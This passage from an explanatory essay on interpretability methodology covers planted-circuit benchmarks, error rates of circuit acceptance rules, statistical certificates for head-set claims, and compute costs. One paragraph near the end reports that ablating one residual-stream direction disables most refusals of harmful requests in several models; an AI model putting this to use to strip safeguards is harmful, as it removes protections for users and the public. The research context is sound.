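They added the third penalty themselves. Without it, components outside the intended circuit also affected the output, so the circuit was not the whole mechanism. They trained the 16 main models until each passed every swap of both kinds on validation data. Compared with compiled models, these models have weights that look much more like those of ordinary trained models, and their accuracy after a circuit search tracks that of ordinary models more closely.

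With such a collection, a researcher can test an acceptance rule in four steps:

1. Pick models that implement unrelated programs, since two versions of one program hardly count as two cases.
2. For each model, prepare the correct circuit and several wrong ones of known kinds, such as the correct circuit with a tenth of its edges missing or exchanged for others.
3. Apply the whole rule to each circuit, including the null searches.
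4. Count wrong acceptances and wrong rejections separately, with confidence intervals.

If the rule accepts 3 wrong circuits in 60 unrelated models, the estimated error rate is 5 percent, but the confidence interval runs from 1 to 14 percent. The same experiment can justify the minimum gain that the rule requires. If correct circuits nearly always gain more than 80 percent and damaged ones nearly always gain less, 80 percent is a sensible minimum for that kind of model, and 50 percent is too lenient.

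The wrong circuits should contain the kinds of errors that searches make. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) compared three search methods on 16 of these models and found that 72 to 81 percent of their errors were missing edges rather than extra ones. A rule that reliably catches extra edges but accepts incomplete circuits would therefore miss most of the errors that searches make.

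### Where planted circuits mislead

A correct circuit can fail a test for technical reasons. Gupta and colleagues defined their circuits as sets of components. Geng and colleagues found that copying only the listed edges into an edge-based test can leave out contributions from the components. They instead kept all of each component's outgoing edges, checked that the outputs matched the originals, and used only circuits that passed this check. The ten circuits they chose agreed with the full model on 97 to 100 percent of held-out answers.

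The known circuits are also correct only for some ablations. Components outside the circuit don't affect the output under resampling or mean ablation, but some do under zero ablation. Gupta and colleagues suggest this may mean the circuits are not entirely true, though it also fits the common view that zero ablation is unreliable. So a rule that uses zero ablation could reject a planted circuit for reasons unrelated to the rule's quality.

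Search methods may also behave differently in these models. Gupta and colleagues found very small gradients, possibly because training continued until the models passed every swap, and this may have handicapped gradient-based methods. They still call the benchmark a worst-case test, arguing that a method that fails on such small models will not succeed on large ones. The small gradients weaken that argument, because a method could fail here for a reason that does not apply to ordinary models.

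Mueller and colleagues trained a similar model with a planted IOI circuit and measured how often each method ranks a true edge above an edge outside the circuit. Guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect ranking would score 1. The best method scored 0.81. Ablating edges one at a time scored only 0.28, although it had the best circuit-model distance of any method on IOI in GPT-2 small. A method's good faithfulness in one model may therefore be weak evidence that it finds the right edges in another. But this was a single planted model, and random rankings averaged 0.44 rather than the expected 0.5, so it would be unwise to rely on these figures alone.

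There are also few cases available. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) found too few distinct pairs of model and task in the collection to train and test its method, so it added more. It then split the cases into 25 for development and 16 held out, keeping related cases in the same group. It also states that no established method produces a provably correct circuit for a real transformer. An error rate measured on planted circuits is therefore evidence about small models with one algorithm each, and applies to a language model only by analogy.

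### A larger check on threshold claims

*The price of knowing how a network computes* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) validates one part of such rules on a much larger scale, the part that decides whether a score really exceeds a threshold. It tests claims of the form "at most k attention heads are enough to carry the answer on more than 90 percent of prompts". To know which claims were true, He, Wu and colleagues computed the success rate of all 16,384 subsets of a set of 14 heads over 2,048 pairs of IOI prompts, in GPT-2 small and five models with the same architecture.

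They then imitated common practice by scoring the candidate sets on a sample of prompts and accepting a claim if the estimated score passed the threshold. When the best set was half a percentage point below the threshold, this procedure accepted the false claim 38 percent of the time with 100 prompts and 16 percent of the time with 2,000. The 38 percent rate is unsurprising because a score near 90 percent has a standard error of 3 percentage points on 100 prompts.

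Their alternative is a certificate, a test that uses one intervention at a time and stops only when the evidence for the claim is strong enough. In its basic form, the data must be 20 times as probable under an average of all the possible mechanisms as under the best-fitting mechanism that would make the claim false. This keeps the chance of accepting a false claim below 5 percent, no matter when the test stops. Certificates accepted none of the false claims in 3,600 trials on the six language models.

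A second test used checkpoints from ten training runs of Pythia-160m and included 855 claims that were false for every set of heads the search had proposed. The search's estimates, computed on the same prompts used for the search, supported 151 of these claims. Certificates accepted a false claim in 163 of 171,000 trials (0.1 percent).

The number of interventions needed grows with the inverse square of the distance to the threshold, so halving the distance quadruples the number. Researchers can therefore predict it from a small pilot. For seven instruction-tuned models with up to 7.6 billion parameters, He and colleagues registered the claims, the candidate sets and the expected number of interventions before the first test. They certified 220 of 223 claims, and 89 percent of the intervention counts fell within the predicted range.

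In the invented example, the equivalent question is whether the circuit's accuracy exceeds 0.90. A score of 0.93 on 100 prompts is not enough to tell, because the interval runs from 0.88 to 0.98, but the same score on 1,000 prompts is. A certificate of this kind does not compare the circuit with random circuits, randomised models or rivals. None of these studies measures the error rate of a complete rule with nulls, a minimum gain and rivals, so a researcher who adopts such a rule should not present its overall error rate as known.

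### Cost on large models

Random circuits usually take little compute. In the example, 100 random circuits on 1,000 prompts take 100,000 evaluations and no new search. The randomised models take more compute. If training one mask takes three hours on a graphics processor, 20 models take 60 hours and 99 take almost 300. The researcher can save time by stopping as soon as one of the 20 matches the candidate, since the p-value will then be at least 0.095 and the circuit has already failed, but stopping early because the results look good is not allowed.

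Some methods are hard to run on a large model even once. According to Mueller and colleagues, ablating every edge separately becomes too slow as models grow, and the mask-training method they tested needs too much memory. When a search takes too much compute to repeat, the researcher can use a less demanding one, such as gradient attribution, for both the candidate and the null cases. Using the less demanding search only for the null cases would make the candidate look better than it is.

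*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that good statistical practice need not take much compute, even on large models. Reinitialising one block, rotating a layer's activations or shuffling the labels requires no retraining and takes at most one forward pass, and repeated draws of the prompts can reuse stored activations. This is true of creating the null cases, but for a circuit found by search, repeating the search on each null case takes most of the compute.

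Results from a smaller model may not hold for a larger one in the same family. A study by He and colleagues compared three related models that all recalled countries' capitals with at least 99.9 percent accuracy. The model with 1.5 billion parameters needed two attention heads to carry the answer, while those with 0.5 billion and 3 billion needed three.

The number of interventions needed also depends on how much the claim rules out. Certifying that some small set of heads is enough took between 32 and 45,000 interventions, because one good set proves it. Certifying that no pair of heads is enough took 100,000 to 300,000, because the test has to exclude every pair. A researcher who can't run that many can drop the claim that the circuit is the smallest possible and keep the claim that it works.

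### Objections to testing at all

Statistical significance is a low bar, as *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* acknowledges, so the rule also requires a minimum gain and a comparison with a rival hypothesis. But some results fail even the significance test, such as those of the sentiment probes on BERT.

Researchers may also choose nulls that make their circuit look good. Shi and colleagues warn that people could misuse their tests in this way and give users misplaced confidence in a faulty hypothesis. In the example, leaving out the randomised models would raise the reported gain from 79 to about 90 percent, and every remaining number would still be accurate. Registration helps only if the registered nulls are suitable, so a reviewer should work out which null relevant to the claim would be hardest to beat, and ask for it if it is missing. Researchers could also choose a minimum gain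 that suits their circuit, but a reader who disagrees with it can compare the reported gain with a different minimum.

Another objection is that tests get in the way of exploration. A researcher looking through a model for interesting behaviour does not yet have a claim to test, and *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* explicitly exempts such work. The exemption ends when the researcher presents the finding as established. By then the researcher has usually looked at the prompts many times, so the test needs new prompts.

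The most practical objection is that an explanation's usefulness matters more than its fit. In work by He and colleagues, removing one direction from the residual stream reduced refusals to at most 1.4 percent in five models that had refused between 65 and 91 percent of harmful requests. Someone who wants to know how easily a model's refusals can be disabled has a clear answer, whether or not that direction fully explains how the model refuses.

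A claim that a circuit is useful also needs a comparison. *CircuitKIT* includes case studies that use circuits to decide which parts of a model to change. It compares these choices with ones made by conventional methods and reports where the circuits help and where they don't. If someone uses a circuit to decide which neurons to prune, the relevant null is pruning the same number by a simpler rule, such as removing those with the smallest weights. A circuit that does no better may still describe the model correctly, but it has not been useful for pruning.
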